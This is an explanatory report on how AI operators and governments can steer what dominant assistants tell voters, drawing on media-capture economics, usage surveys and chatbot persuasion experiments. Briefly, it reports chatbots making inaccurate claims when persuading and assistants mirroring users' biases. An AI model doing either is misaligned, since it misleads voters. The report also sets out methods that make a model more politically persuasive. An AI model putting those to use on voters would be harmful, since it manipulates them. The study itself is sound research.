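# Who controls what a dominant AI platform tells a nation about politics

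## How an AI assistant's political answers are set, and by whom

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a network of numerical weights that a developer adjusts using an enormous quantity of text until the network can predict how a passage continues. The company that runs the assistant adds instructions, filters, a search tool and a user interface. The best-known assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and people ask all of them political questions. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February 2026 poll in which 39 percent of American voters said they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections.

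A control point is any component or setting through which the operator can change the assistant's answers, and so change what a great many people read about a candidate. Control points create three dangers. The first is insider capture, in which an owner, executive or employee uses them for private political ends. The second is state pressure, in which a government uses law, contracts, threats or favours to change what the platform tells people. The third is a lack of regulator access, meaning that no public authority has the legal and practical ability to inspect the platform's systems, data and records. Missing access does not change any answers itself, but it can let insider capture and state pressure go undetected.

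### One question and seven control points

During the 2026 primaries Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), Claude first declined. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude gave her voter guides, described each race and recommended voting for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over council member Nithya Raman to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude's refusal, its later willingness to answer, the guides it chose and the candidate it recommended all depended on choices other people had made earlier.

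*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how the methods that make AI systems safe could also serve a censor, compares those choices systematically. It divides control into pre-training filtering, post-training, and control while the system runs, and rates each by the access, computing power and expertise it requires, how easily someone can modify it, and how deep the change goes. For the first four entries here, this report uses the paper's ratings of what each method requires and how deep it goes. The report adds the judgements on speed and visibility, and everything on retrieval, memory and display.

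| Control point | Who can change it | Cost | Speed | Depth | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Developer's data staff; indirectly, anyone who can fill or censor the web | Very high | Slow: needs a new training run | Fundamental | Rarely, unless the developer opens its data |
| Post-training | Developer; anyone who holds the weights | Moderate to high | Days to months | Persistent | Only by repeated testing |
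| System prompt | Staff with access to the live service | Negligible | Immediate | Superficial | Yes if the operator publishes it; otherwise by testing |
| Output filter | Same staff | Moderate to build, then low | Immediate | Superficial | Sometimes, when an answer vanishes |
| Retrieval | Operator and its suppliers; indirectly, publishers and campaigns | Low to moderate | Immediate | Leaves the model alone but supplies the news | Partly, through the links |
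| Memory and personalisation | Operator; in part the user | Low | Immediate | Superficial, and different for each user | Hardly |
| Display and advertising | Operator | Low | Immediate | Leaves the answer's text alone | Yes, on one's own screen |

Pre-training data is the text from which the base model first learns, most of it from the web. Developers clean it with lists of blocked sites, counts of forbidden words and classifiers, which are models that sort documents. Any of these tools could remove a political subject as readily as spam. A keyword list can cut out a particular event, and a good classifier can cut out a point of view. The model then cannot produce the missing information unless later training or the conversation itself supplies it. Changing the filter is expensive because the developer must train the model again. In *State media control influences large language models*,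 Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) would ideally have compared models trained on different mixtures of text, but they found that "prohibitively expensive" and added text to an existing model instead. Filtering would have been a poor way to sway Taylor's vote for mayor, since it cannot remove information about a contest that took shape after the developer stopped collecting text. It better suits someone who wants people to gradually hear less about a subject or a tradition of thought.

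Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant and sets how it answers questions, what it refuses and how it frames issues. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Whoever chooses and instructs the raters therefore decides much of the assistant's politics. Other methods replace the raters with written principles, which Ball and Hackemann consider easier to manipulate because editing a document takes less work than gathering new preferences. Anthropic uses a related approach, and its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the assistant as conservative or liberal. This kind of training probably influenced Claude's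 first reply to Taylor.

Post-training changes a model's weights, so its effects persist across conversations, but they are layered over what the model learned earlier. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) points out that online communities soon got open models to stop refusing requests, and that the American company Perplexity "uncensored" the Chinese model DeepSeek shortly after its release. Such changes require access to the weights, which the operators of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release.

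The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. It is the easiest control to change because it is only text. An employee with access to the live service can rewrite a sentence without a training run or much technical skill, and new conversations start from the new wording. Editing the prompt also changes the model least, since the weights stay the same and deleting the sentence brings back the old behaviour, but the edit reaches every voter who uses the assistant. Anthropic says its own prompt is "not a foolproof method" of securing balance but can make "a substantial difference".

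Anthropic publishes its prompts, so outsiders can watch them change. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, tells the model to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and lets it decline to give a one-word answer. Three weeks earlier, the blogger Willison (2026) had recorded a passage about Anthropic's own dealings with the US government, whose export controls had led the company to suspend two models in June. The passage instructed Claude to confirm the episode and give a fair account of it without personal opinions. This does not look partisan, but within weeks Anthropic had set the terms on which its assistant would discuss a political matter involving the company itself. Other operators are less open, and Metaxa and Engler describe the disclosure of prompt changes across the industry as inconsistent. Elon Musk's company xAI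 has acknowledged that a change to the software behind its assistant Grok steered it towards one political topic.

An output filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. Like the prompt, it leaves the model unchanged, but it is blunter, since it can suppress an answer about a candidate more easily than it can argue for one. Users occasionally see a filter act. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. When the filter acts before any text appears, the user cannot tell whether training, a prompt or a filter produced the refusal. Two services that advertise the same model can also answer differently because their filters differ.

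For Taylor's question, retrieval, the step in which an assistant searches for and selects sources, probably mattered more than anything the model had learned. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 wordings of questions about the US midterms, they searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. The operator decides what the assistant searches and which suppliers it relies on. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT takes American voting information from Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press, both respectable suppliers that OpenAI chose for all its users.

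Source selection can also go wrong without anyone intending it. States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the platforms sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Outsiders can also influence which sources the platforms use. The Columbia political scientist Yamil Velez told reporters that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, and campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Users can open the links beneath an answer, but they can't see which pages the search passed over.

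Taylor had to state her politics, but an assistant with a memory may already have them stored. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024 and its competitors followed. Metaxa and Engler list names, jobs, locations, preferences and past conversations among the things that such features store. Users can usually switch memory off, but the operator decides what to keep and how much weight to give it. David Rand, a Cornell researcher on AI persuasion, warns that assistants tend to mirror the user's biases and describe candidates from the user's point of view. Leaning towards each user is different from leaning towards the owner's party, but it makes the owner's lean harder to detect, because personalisation could innocently explain why two neighbours get different answers.

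The last point of control is the interface. Metaxa and Engler argue that how it cites and displays sources, especially journalism, can influence users separately from the answer itself. What appears around the answer, including advertising, can also influence them. OpenAI bars political advertising from ChatGPT for the 2026 election cycle and has undertaken not to optimise answers for revenue, but both are company policies that it may revise.

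### Slant that somebody ordered, and slant that nobody did

A lopsided answer does not prove deliberate steering, which means that a person changed a control point in order to move political answers. Substantial evidence shows that slant can also arise unintentionally from the training text, the languages and the raters' tastes.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training sets of three model families and used other language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by at least 1.66 to 1 and by more than 6 to 1 in one post-training set. The researchers then put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites to the models, 2,160 times each in varied wordings. Across eight policy issues, the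 stance of the data and the stance of the models correlated at 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the pattern before post-training. Such a result could arise without any owner intending it. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the imbalance in the data, because in validation the labelling missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. However, the study compared only eight issues, a correlation cannot establish the cause, and the models are smaller than the commercial assistants.

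Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of an open training set, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them. After the team trained an open model further on 6,400 scripted news documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The slant in the news was intended, but Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional, although states could now pursue it on purpose. Small languages look especially exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*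 (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

A developer can steer a model's political answers with a defensible aim. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data, on the ground that Russian law suppresses opposing views. So the intent to steer does not by itself distinguish abuse from ordinary editing. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Metaxa and Engler argue that every company chooses its model's politics, including those that choose neutrality. Ball and Hackemann offer a narrower test, counting control as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, or when it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see the decision and have no recourse against it. By that test, TildeOpen's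 published filter fares well, while a secret edit made on behalf of an owner's party fares badly, even if the edit changes answers less.

A political slant in an AI assistant's answers can look the same from outside whether someone ordered it or it arose by accident. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* uses "censorship" only for restrictions that a government mandates, as distinct from bias that a model inherits, but applying that distinction requires knowing about the mandate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models from different regions and finds the influences of training data, language and moderation policy hard to separate because the models are black boxes. The evidence that would distinguish an order from an accident is mostly in rater instructions, prompt histories and internal messages. Only insiders hold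 these, but a regulator with access could demand them.

### A private answer, a search list and a broadcast

A television bulletin reaches every viewer in the same words. Rivals can record it, and a regulator can replay it when someone complains. A search engine already weakens that common record because its rankings vary, but it shows several named sources side by side and lets the reader choose among pages that other people can also open.

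A generated answer merges the sources into one text, written for one person. Metaxa and Engler describe such answers as dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. The wording can change from one request to the next because of chance, a new web page or an unannounced adjustment. Google's AI-written search summaries disappear when the user closes the page. Nobody can find out today what an assistant would have answered last month unless someone recorded the answer at the time. Any history that survives is stored in the user's account on the provider's servers. An operator could therefore slant one answer in twenty, or only the answers to undecided voters in one region, and the losing party would have no public recording to use as evidence, as it would with a news broadcast.

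An assistant's conversational format gives users some protection. Unlike someone watching the news, they can ask for the opposing case or for sources. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, checked some of the links in Claude's summary before he filled out his ballot. But these tools appeal to people because they save work. Powers spent one hour on research for this vote, compared with perhaps 20 for his previous one. Questioning an answer takes time, and it mainly helps people who already suspect something is wrong.

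### How the dangers combine

Governments can command by law but seldom build the models, so, as Ball and Hackemann explain, they work mainly through the companies that do. An official who wants gentler answers about a minister can press an owner who has a licence or contract at stake, and the owner can comply by editing one sentence of the assistant's instructions. Because the change is made inside the company, users could not tell whether the owner acted from conviction or fear. The effect may also cross borders. Separate versions for each country cost money, and Ball and Hackemann argue that providers may be tempted to apply the strictest government's rules to everyone.

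Peter describes an old instance of the same bargain. English authorities licensed printing presses to control what people printed, and the licences eventually gave a London guild a near-monopoly that lasted almost two centuries. This arrangement left the state with fewer printers to supervise and protected the guild's printers from competitors.

Companies have made promises against both dangers. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of intended model behaviour, the company promises to be open about adapting that behaviour through system messages or because of local law. It also forbids localisation from overriding its higher principles, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 revision with the earlier text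 and found these "red line" principles unchanged. The legal exception is understandable, but a government could use it to influence the assistant's answers through legislation. The promises are even weaker against insider capture, since they last only as long as the people in charge choose to keep them.

Ball and Hackemann judge that the US constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship on AI systems, but that the First Amendment might to some extent protect a private company that manipulates its own systems. A regulator with the power to read a company's prompts and demand corrections is also well placed to pressure the company, so it matters a great deal whether the regulator answers to the government of the day.

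### What would count as one platform mediating a nation's politics

One AI platform mediates a nation's political information when most citizens learn about candidates and public controversies mainly through its answers, few of them regularly check those answers elsewhere, and one operator can change the answers for all of them from one place. No known democracy gets its political information from a single assistant. Attention share, the part of people's total news consumption that goes to one source, is a better guide to dependence on one platform than the number of users, because a voter who asks an assistant and also reads two newspapers is not dependent on the assistant.

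Counting brands can also mislead about who controls political answers. Anthropic, for example, lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. If a country had ten popular assistants that all ran on one developer's model, ten operators would write the system prompts, but one developer would choose the training data. If it instead had one popular app that let users choose among rival models, control over training would be split among several developers. The app's owner would still control the system prompt, search and the screen, which are the easiest and quickest controls to change before an election.

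## Why a single source is easier to capture: economic models and measured audience shares

The more independent operators a country has, the more of them a government must win over before it can keep a scandal from voters. Economists' formal models of this effect help explain what changes when one assistant supplies most of a country's political news. Surveys and usage records give a rough idea of how much of that news assistants supply today.

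### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the grabbing hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models an incumbent politician who is either good or bad. Voters cannot tell which by election day, because some policies take years to show results. If the incumbent is bad, the media obtain proof of it with probability q. They cannot invent proof, so the incumbent can influence the news only by paying outlets not to publish the proof they have.

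Four quantities determine whether an incumbent can pay news outlets to suppress a story. The number of outlets is n. The audience revenue an outlet would earn by breaking the story alone is a, and outlets share it if several publish. The value of re-election to the incumbent is r. The cost to the incumbent of giving an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit is τ, which is high when laws and courts make favours risky. The benefit need not be cash. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and its car business could gain from import restrictions or subsidies for new cars.

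Suppose that every outlet but one has agreed to keep quiet. The last one could publish, take the whole audience and earn a, so it will refuse any offer worth less. Every outlet can reason this way, so the incumbent has to offer each of them the full a, even though they would have had to share that sum if they had all published. Paying only some of them is useless, because in this model a single report informs every voter. Silence therefore costs n × τ × a in total, and the incumbent buys it only if re-election is worth at least that much. The media are captured when

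n ≤ r / (τ × a)

Suppose the story is worth $10 million to an outlet that has it alone, the incumbent spends $2 to deliver $1 of favours, and re-election is worth $100 million. The right-hand side is then 5. Silencing one outlet costs $20 million and silencing three costs $60 million, so the incumbent pays in both cases. Silencing ten would cost $200 million, so the story comes out. If re-election were worth only $50 million, silencing three outlets would cost more than it was worth, and the story would come out with three outlets too.

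Voters do much worse when the media are captured. Suppose half of all politicians are good and the media find proof against a bad one 60 percent of the time. With free media, voters have a 65 percent chance of a good politician in the second term. With captured media, incumbents never lose and the chance is 50 percent, the same as if voters had picked at random. A lack of scandals doesn't show that the media are free, because in a version of Besley and Prat's model where politicians choose how much to steal, scandal-free countries have either very independent media or very pliable ones.

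Besley and Prat also let new outlets enter the market at a fixed cost. Higher entry costs mean fewer outlets and easier capture. Bribes also attract entrants, so a captured market can contain several outlets that all take bribes, as with the five in the example above.

Besley and Prat's evidence for all this is suggestive at best. Across 88 countries, chief executives had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers held more than 75 percent of the market, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in the concentrated markets. Besley and Prat call the comparison crude and warn against reading it causally. The causation may well run the other way, with long-lived governments concentrating the press. Better evidence that governments pay for silence comes from Peru, where Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief kept records of the bribes he paid.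 The media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did.

The theory needs one adjustment for AI assistants, which do little reporting and mostly pass on what newspapers and broadcasters have found. If most voters relied on one assistant that left out a scandal, the government would have contained most of the damage even if ten newspapers published it. For those voters, n is one regardless of how many newspapers there are. The assistant's dominance also doesn't raise the price of capturing it, since in the formula an outlet costs τ × a regardless of how many rivals it has.

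The cost of passing on favours, τ, may also be low for AI companies. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned media and highest for private media with many shareholders. They also expect it to be lower for owners with other businesses than for independent owners. The companies behind the big assistants often have many shareholders, which should raise τ. But they also sell cloud computing, need permits for data centres and depend on export rules, so a government can reward or punish them without mentioning the news.

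### An owner who needs no bribe

In Besley and Prat's account, the government has to pay outlets because they would rather publish. An owner who wants a particular candidate to win needs no payment and gives up only some audience revenue. *Media Power* (Prat 2018) measures what such an owner could achieve, defining a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would with unbiased reporting. Nobody knows in advance how voters would respond to a slanted source, so Prat calculates an upper bound from pessimistic assumptions.

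The main factor is attention share. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), illustrates it with a country of 20 million people and two television channels. The channels have 10 million viewers each and would rank equally in ordinary ratings. The first channel's viewers follow no other news, so it has 50 percent of the country's attention. The second channel's viewers also read newspapers and websites, so it has only 18.75 percent.

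Prat's 2015 draft of *Media Power* sets out the pessimistic assumptions. The owner cares only about getting candidate A elected and publishes only items that favour A. Voters do not suspect anything and do not switch to another source. In the simplest version, each voter remembers a single news item. If the owner's attention share is a (the letter now stands for attention, not revenue), a fraction a of voters remember an item from the owner and vote for A. The rest vote as they would have with honest news. Solving for the point at which A reaches half the vote gives the power index:

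power = a / (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

The index is the largest lead under honest coverage that the owner could erase. With an attention share of 20 percent it is 0.25, which means a lead of 25 points, or 62.5 percent to 37.5. The 20 percent who remember the owner's item all vote for A, and 37.5 percent of the other 80 add 30 points, which brings A to 50. At 50 percent the index reaches 1, because half the electorate votes for A on the owner's word even if A would otherwise have no support. At 80 percent the formula gives 4, which the cap reduces to 1. So in the worst case an owner has complete control with half of the nation's attention, long before becoming its only source.

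Real voters are not all so trusting. According to Columbia Business School's account of Prat's work with Patrick Kennedy, the owner of a country's only source could sway every vote if all voters were naive and none if all were sophisticated. In the 2015 draft, Prat calculates that 8.5 percent of voters might be naive, using an estimate of Fox News's effect on the 2000 presidential election. The table applies the formula to that share and to the 25 percent that the Columbia account uses as an illustration. The last column compares the index with the margins of US presidential elections over 50 years, following Prat's method.

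| Attention share | Lead the owner could overturn if all voters are naive | If 25 percent are naive | If 8.5 percent are naive | Chance of being able to swing a US presidential election, 8.5 percent naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 25 points | 5.3 points | 1.7 points | 11 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 points | 14.3 points | 4.4 points | 29 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 points | 25 points | 7.3 points | 45 percent |

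When most voters are sceptical, an owner gains a lot of influence by increasing its share of the nation's attention from half to four-fifths. Even if only 8.5 percent of voters are naive, an owner with 80 percent of attention could decide nearly half of presidential elections. These figures describe what an owner could do and don't measure whether any owner would do it. They are also based on a persuasion rate from cable television, and conversations with an assistant may persuade people at a different rate.

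In the 2015 draft, Prat assumes that voters see the items a source reports but not how many it held back, and notes that the owner would have less power if voters knew that number. This assumption suits AI assistants better than television, because viewers can at least compare a bulletin with a rival's, which is harder to do with a private answer.

### Variety from a monopolist, and the cost of being caught

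The economist Peter Steiner argued in 1952 that a monopolist might serve listeners better than competitors would. Suppose that 78 of every 100 radio listeners want popular music, 17 want classical and 5 want talk. Three competing stations will all play popular music, because each gets 26 listeners that way, more than the 17 it would get by playing classical. A fourth station would do the same. A single owner of three stations gains nothing by competing with itself, so it would offer one station of each kind and reach all 100 listeners. In their work on radio, Berry and Waldfogel cite Steiner on inefficient variety and point to evidence that, leaving aside the benefits to listeners, free entry produces far more stations than their advertising value would justify.

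Steiner's argument partly applies to politics. Rival news outlets can crowd around the largest group of voters, while one assistant can explain a pension reform differently to a farmer, a nurse and a student. It may serve small parties' supporters better than channels that all compete for the median viewer. But Steiner's monopolist offers variety because it brings in listeners, and has no reason to offer any particular fact that would embarrass a minister. One owner still controls all three stations, so one payment still silences them. Because a monopolist might be worse at exposing scandals even if it serves varied tastes better, I would not treat Steiner as an answer to Besley and Prat.

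A better protection against slant is that it can cost a company money. In Besley and Prat's theory, captured outlets lose the audience that good political reporting would have brought, so a larger commercial market makes capture more expensive. Prat cites research by Durante and Knight showing that a minority of Italian television viewers did switch channels when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. Trust also seems to matter more for chatbots than for social media. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17 percent of non-users, and use was higher in countries with more trust. Some of that correlation must come from use building trust, but a company could still expect to lose some users if they caught it slanting answers.

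I doubt that this protection is strong for a dominant assistant. Users have to notice the slant before they can leave over it, and most do not seem to be looking for it. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports a British survey in which more than 75 percent of respondents saw AI-generated political information as neutral. Politics is also a small part of what people use assistants for. Someone who relies on one for spreadsheets and emails would give up a lot by leaving over an unfair summary of a mayoral race, and would have to find a comparable product elsewhere. A newspaper that loses its readers' trust on politics loses much more of its business.

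### How many people ask AI about politics

Half of American adults use chatbots, and ChatGPT is well ahead of the rest. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 44 percent use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, followed by Copilot and Meta AI. About one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. These shares overlap because many people use more than one chatbot. Among adults under 50, 57 percent use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults.

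Relying on ChatGPT for politics is different from using it, and estimates of that reliance vary widely. The Pew Research Center's polls include an August 2025 survey, a December 2025 question on breaking news that Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported, and an October 2026 survey of 5,273 adults that the local news site Fingerlakes1.com covered in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, and caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) presents a May survey of 1,892 voters by the polling firm Change Research. Metaxa and Engler also cite a poll from March 2026.

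| What Americans reported | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get news from AI at least occasionally | March 2026 | 46 percent | Metaxa and Engler |
| Have used AI to understand politics, at least rarely | March 2026 | 39 percent | Metaxa and Engler |
| Plan to seek political information from chatbots | May 2026 | 15 percent | caucusai |
| Use chatbots for getting news | February 2026 | 13 percent | Gottfried and colleagues |
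| Plan to research the midterms with a language model | 2026 | 9 percent | CSIS |
| Get news from chatbots often or sometimes | August 2025 | 9 percent | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8 percent | *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* |
| Turn first to a chatbot for breaking news | December 2025 | 1 percent | Mediaite |

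The figures differ mostly because the surveys asked different questions. "At least rarely" includes someone who once asked ChatGPT what a filibuster is. Pew's 8 percent figure is the most relevant to elections because Pew asked about actual use a few weeks before the vote. Change Research asked about intentions and recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, which probably favoured people comfortable with new technology.

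British figures show the same problem. A survey of more than 2,000 adults by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, announced in LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026), found that political use of chatbots is growing. XYZ reports that 20.3 percent of Britons now use chatbots to look for political information, up from 9 percent in 2024. Only 4.5 percent had asked a chatbot whom to vote for in the local elections. CSIS gives 9 percent for British political use, which matches the older LSE figure. But *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates, from a survey a week after the 2024 general election, that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters may have used AI for information relevant to their vote.

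The British figures are much lower when the question is about news in the past week. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026 and found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 percent, according to the University of Oxford. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) puts Britain at 4 percent, the lowest of any market, and reports no increase there or in the United States, France or Germany. Use doubled to 14 percent in South Korea and to 12 percent in Greece, according to Press Gazette. Britons may well be asking chatbots more questions about parties and policies without changing where they get the day's news.

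*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that one in ten Dutch citizens said they planned to use chatbot voting advice in the October 2025 parliamentary election. That is a high figure for a tool most people had used for only a year or two, but it measures plans rather than actual use. The evidence for Brazil is thinner. The Reuters Institute names Latin America among the regions driving the growth in chatbot use for news, and finds that Brazilians who use chatbots this way mostly ask follow-up questions about stories. Framing matters more in these answers than in a list of headlines because the chatbot is interpreting the news.

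### Answers that people did not ask a chatbot for

Search engines may bring AI answers to far more voters than chatbots do. Six in ten American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 13 percent use chatbots for news. Google says its AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to CSIS. In Britain, XYZ reports, 24.6 percent of people get political information from these summaries, slightly more than get it from chatbots. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* describes a YouGov study in which 85 percent of British online searchers had used a search engine in the past 30 days, and almost a third had used an AI assistant.

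This matters for capture because people see the summary without choosing an assistant. A voter who has never opened ChatGPT can still read a generated paragraph about a candidate's record. The Reuters Institute notes that Google disables the summaries for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. However, they do appear for background questions related to the news, which include many questions about candidates.

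### What surveys miss, and how close any country is

Self-reports miss some of this use and exaggerate some of it. One in ten Americans in the Pew survey were not sure whether they had read an AI summary. People also forget, and the Reuters Institute warns that they tend to give answers that make them look good. Self-reports also miss second-hand influence, such as through a friend who asked an assistant or a journalist who used one to prepare an interview. A survey that counts users does not measure how much of each person's news comes from the assistant, the figure Prat's index requires.

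Kennedy and Prat (2019) estimated shares of attention in 36 countries by recording which news sources each person followed and, lacking data on time spent, dividing that person's attention equally among them. The same method gives a rough estimate for chatbots. If the 13 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots each follow four other sources, all chatbots together have 2.6 percent of the nation's attention, and ChatGPT alone has less. Each of the 36 countries already had at least one media organisation with 8 percent or more, and British competition authorities objected in the Sky case to a merger that would have given one owner about 10 percent.

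Even that rough estimate could be too high, because the people who use chatbots for news tend to follow a lot of other news. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. Only 1 percent of respondents worldwide called AI their main source. Young adults are more exposed, with 17 percent of the youngest using chatbots for news compared with 5 percent of the oldest, so one assistant could matter a lot to first-time voters while the national average stays low.

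Usage records don't depend on people's memory, but they have other problems. Metaxa and Engler cite a study that puts language models at 2.9 percent of all time spent online. That figure includes homework, programming and every other use, and it leaves out television and print, so it cannot be turned into a share of political attention. Only the companies hold the logs that would show how many people asked about an election and what they read in reply.

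Governments can also speed up concentration by picking an assistant for their citizens. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that Estonia would provide a version of ChatGPT to secondary-school students, and in December 2025 xAI and El Salvador announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million public-school pupils. These are education programmes, and nobody has shown that they change where families get political news. But they give one company a head start with future voters and give the government a contract it can threaten to cancel.

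No country with survey data is close to having a single AI source for politics. ChatGPT leads by a wide margin in the United States, but most Americans never get news from a chatbot, and those who do usually have other sources. A single source is more likely to emerge through search. If a country's dominant search engine began to answer most political questions itself, and its users stopped opening the links, one operator could gain half of the nation's attention without persuading anyone to adopt a new product.

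## How far a slanted source moves voters: experiments and television ownership studies

Prat's index gives the largest lead that an owner could overturn, based on an assumption about how many voters believe whatever the owner shows them. Researchers have also measured how far slanted sources actually move people. Some pay volunteers to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and record their opinions before and after. Others compare election results in towns that received a slanted television channel with results in towns that did not. The chatbot trials mostly measure opinions after a few minutes of paid attention, while the television studies measure votes after years of ordinary viewing. All of this research took place where people had other sources of news, so applying it to a country with one dominant assistant takes some guesswork.

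### One conversation with a chatbot that takes sides

Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans and asked how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The team then randomly assigned each person a chatbot programmed to argue for one of the candidates, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and the participants knew it would try to persuade them. Each conversation lasted three rounds of messages.

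On the 0-to-100 scale used in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the previous two elections. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. When the team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The largest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

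These differences probably reflect how settled people's opinions were. Most Americans had a firm view of Trump by 2024, and far fewer had one on psychedelics. Rand told Scientific American that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. A slanted assistant would therefore have the best chance of swaying voters in contests that get little coverage, such as a local referendum or the election of a judge.

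People can move on a 100-point scale without changing their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports Rand's estimate that one in 25 Americans and about one in 10 Canadians and Poles said afterwards that they intended to vote differently. Even these figures measure what participants told the experimenters they intended to do, not how they voted.

The chatbots relied more on politeness and evidence than on emotional appeals, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the facts were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though every chatbot had the same instruction to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that the models contain more information that favours one side than the other.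 If so, an operator could treat two candidates identically and still give their supporters information of unequal quality.

### What an operator can do to make a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which settings most affect how well AI models persuade. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word argument that the same model had written.

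Post-training had the largest effect. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024, a much larger commercial model.

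Prompting the model to concentrate on facts and evidence also made it more persuasive. It moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to each person's characteristics and views added less than half a point, and using ten times more computing power in training added 1.6 points. A party with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, but unlike the operator of a popular assistant, it would still have to get people to use it.

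An operator might also change how persuasive its assistant is without meaning to. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o were about the same size but had different post-training. The newer one moved people 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

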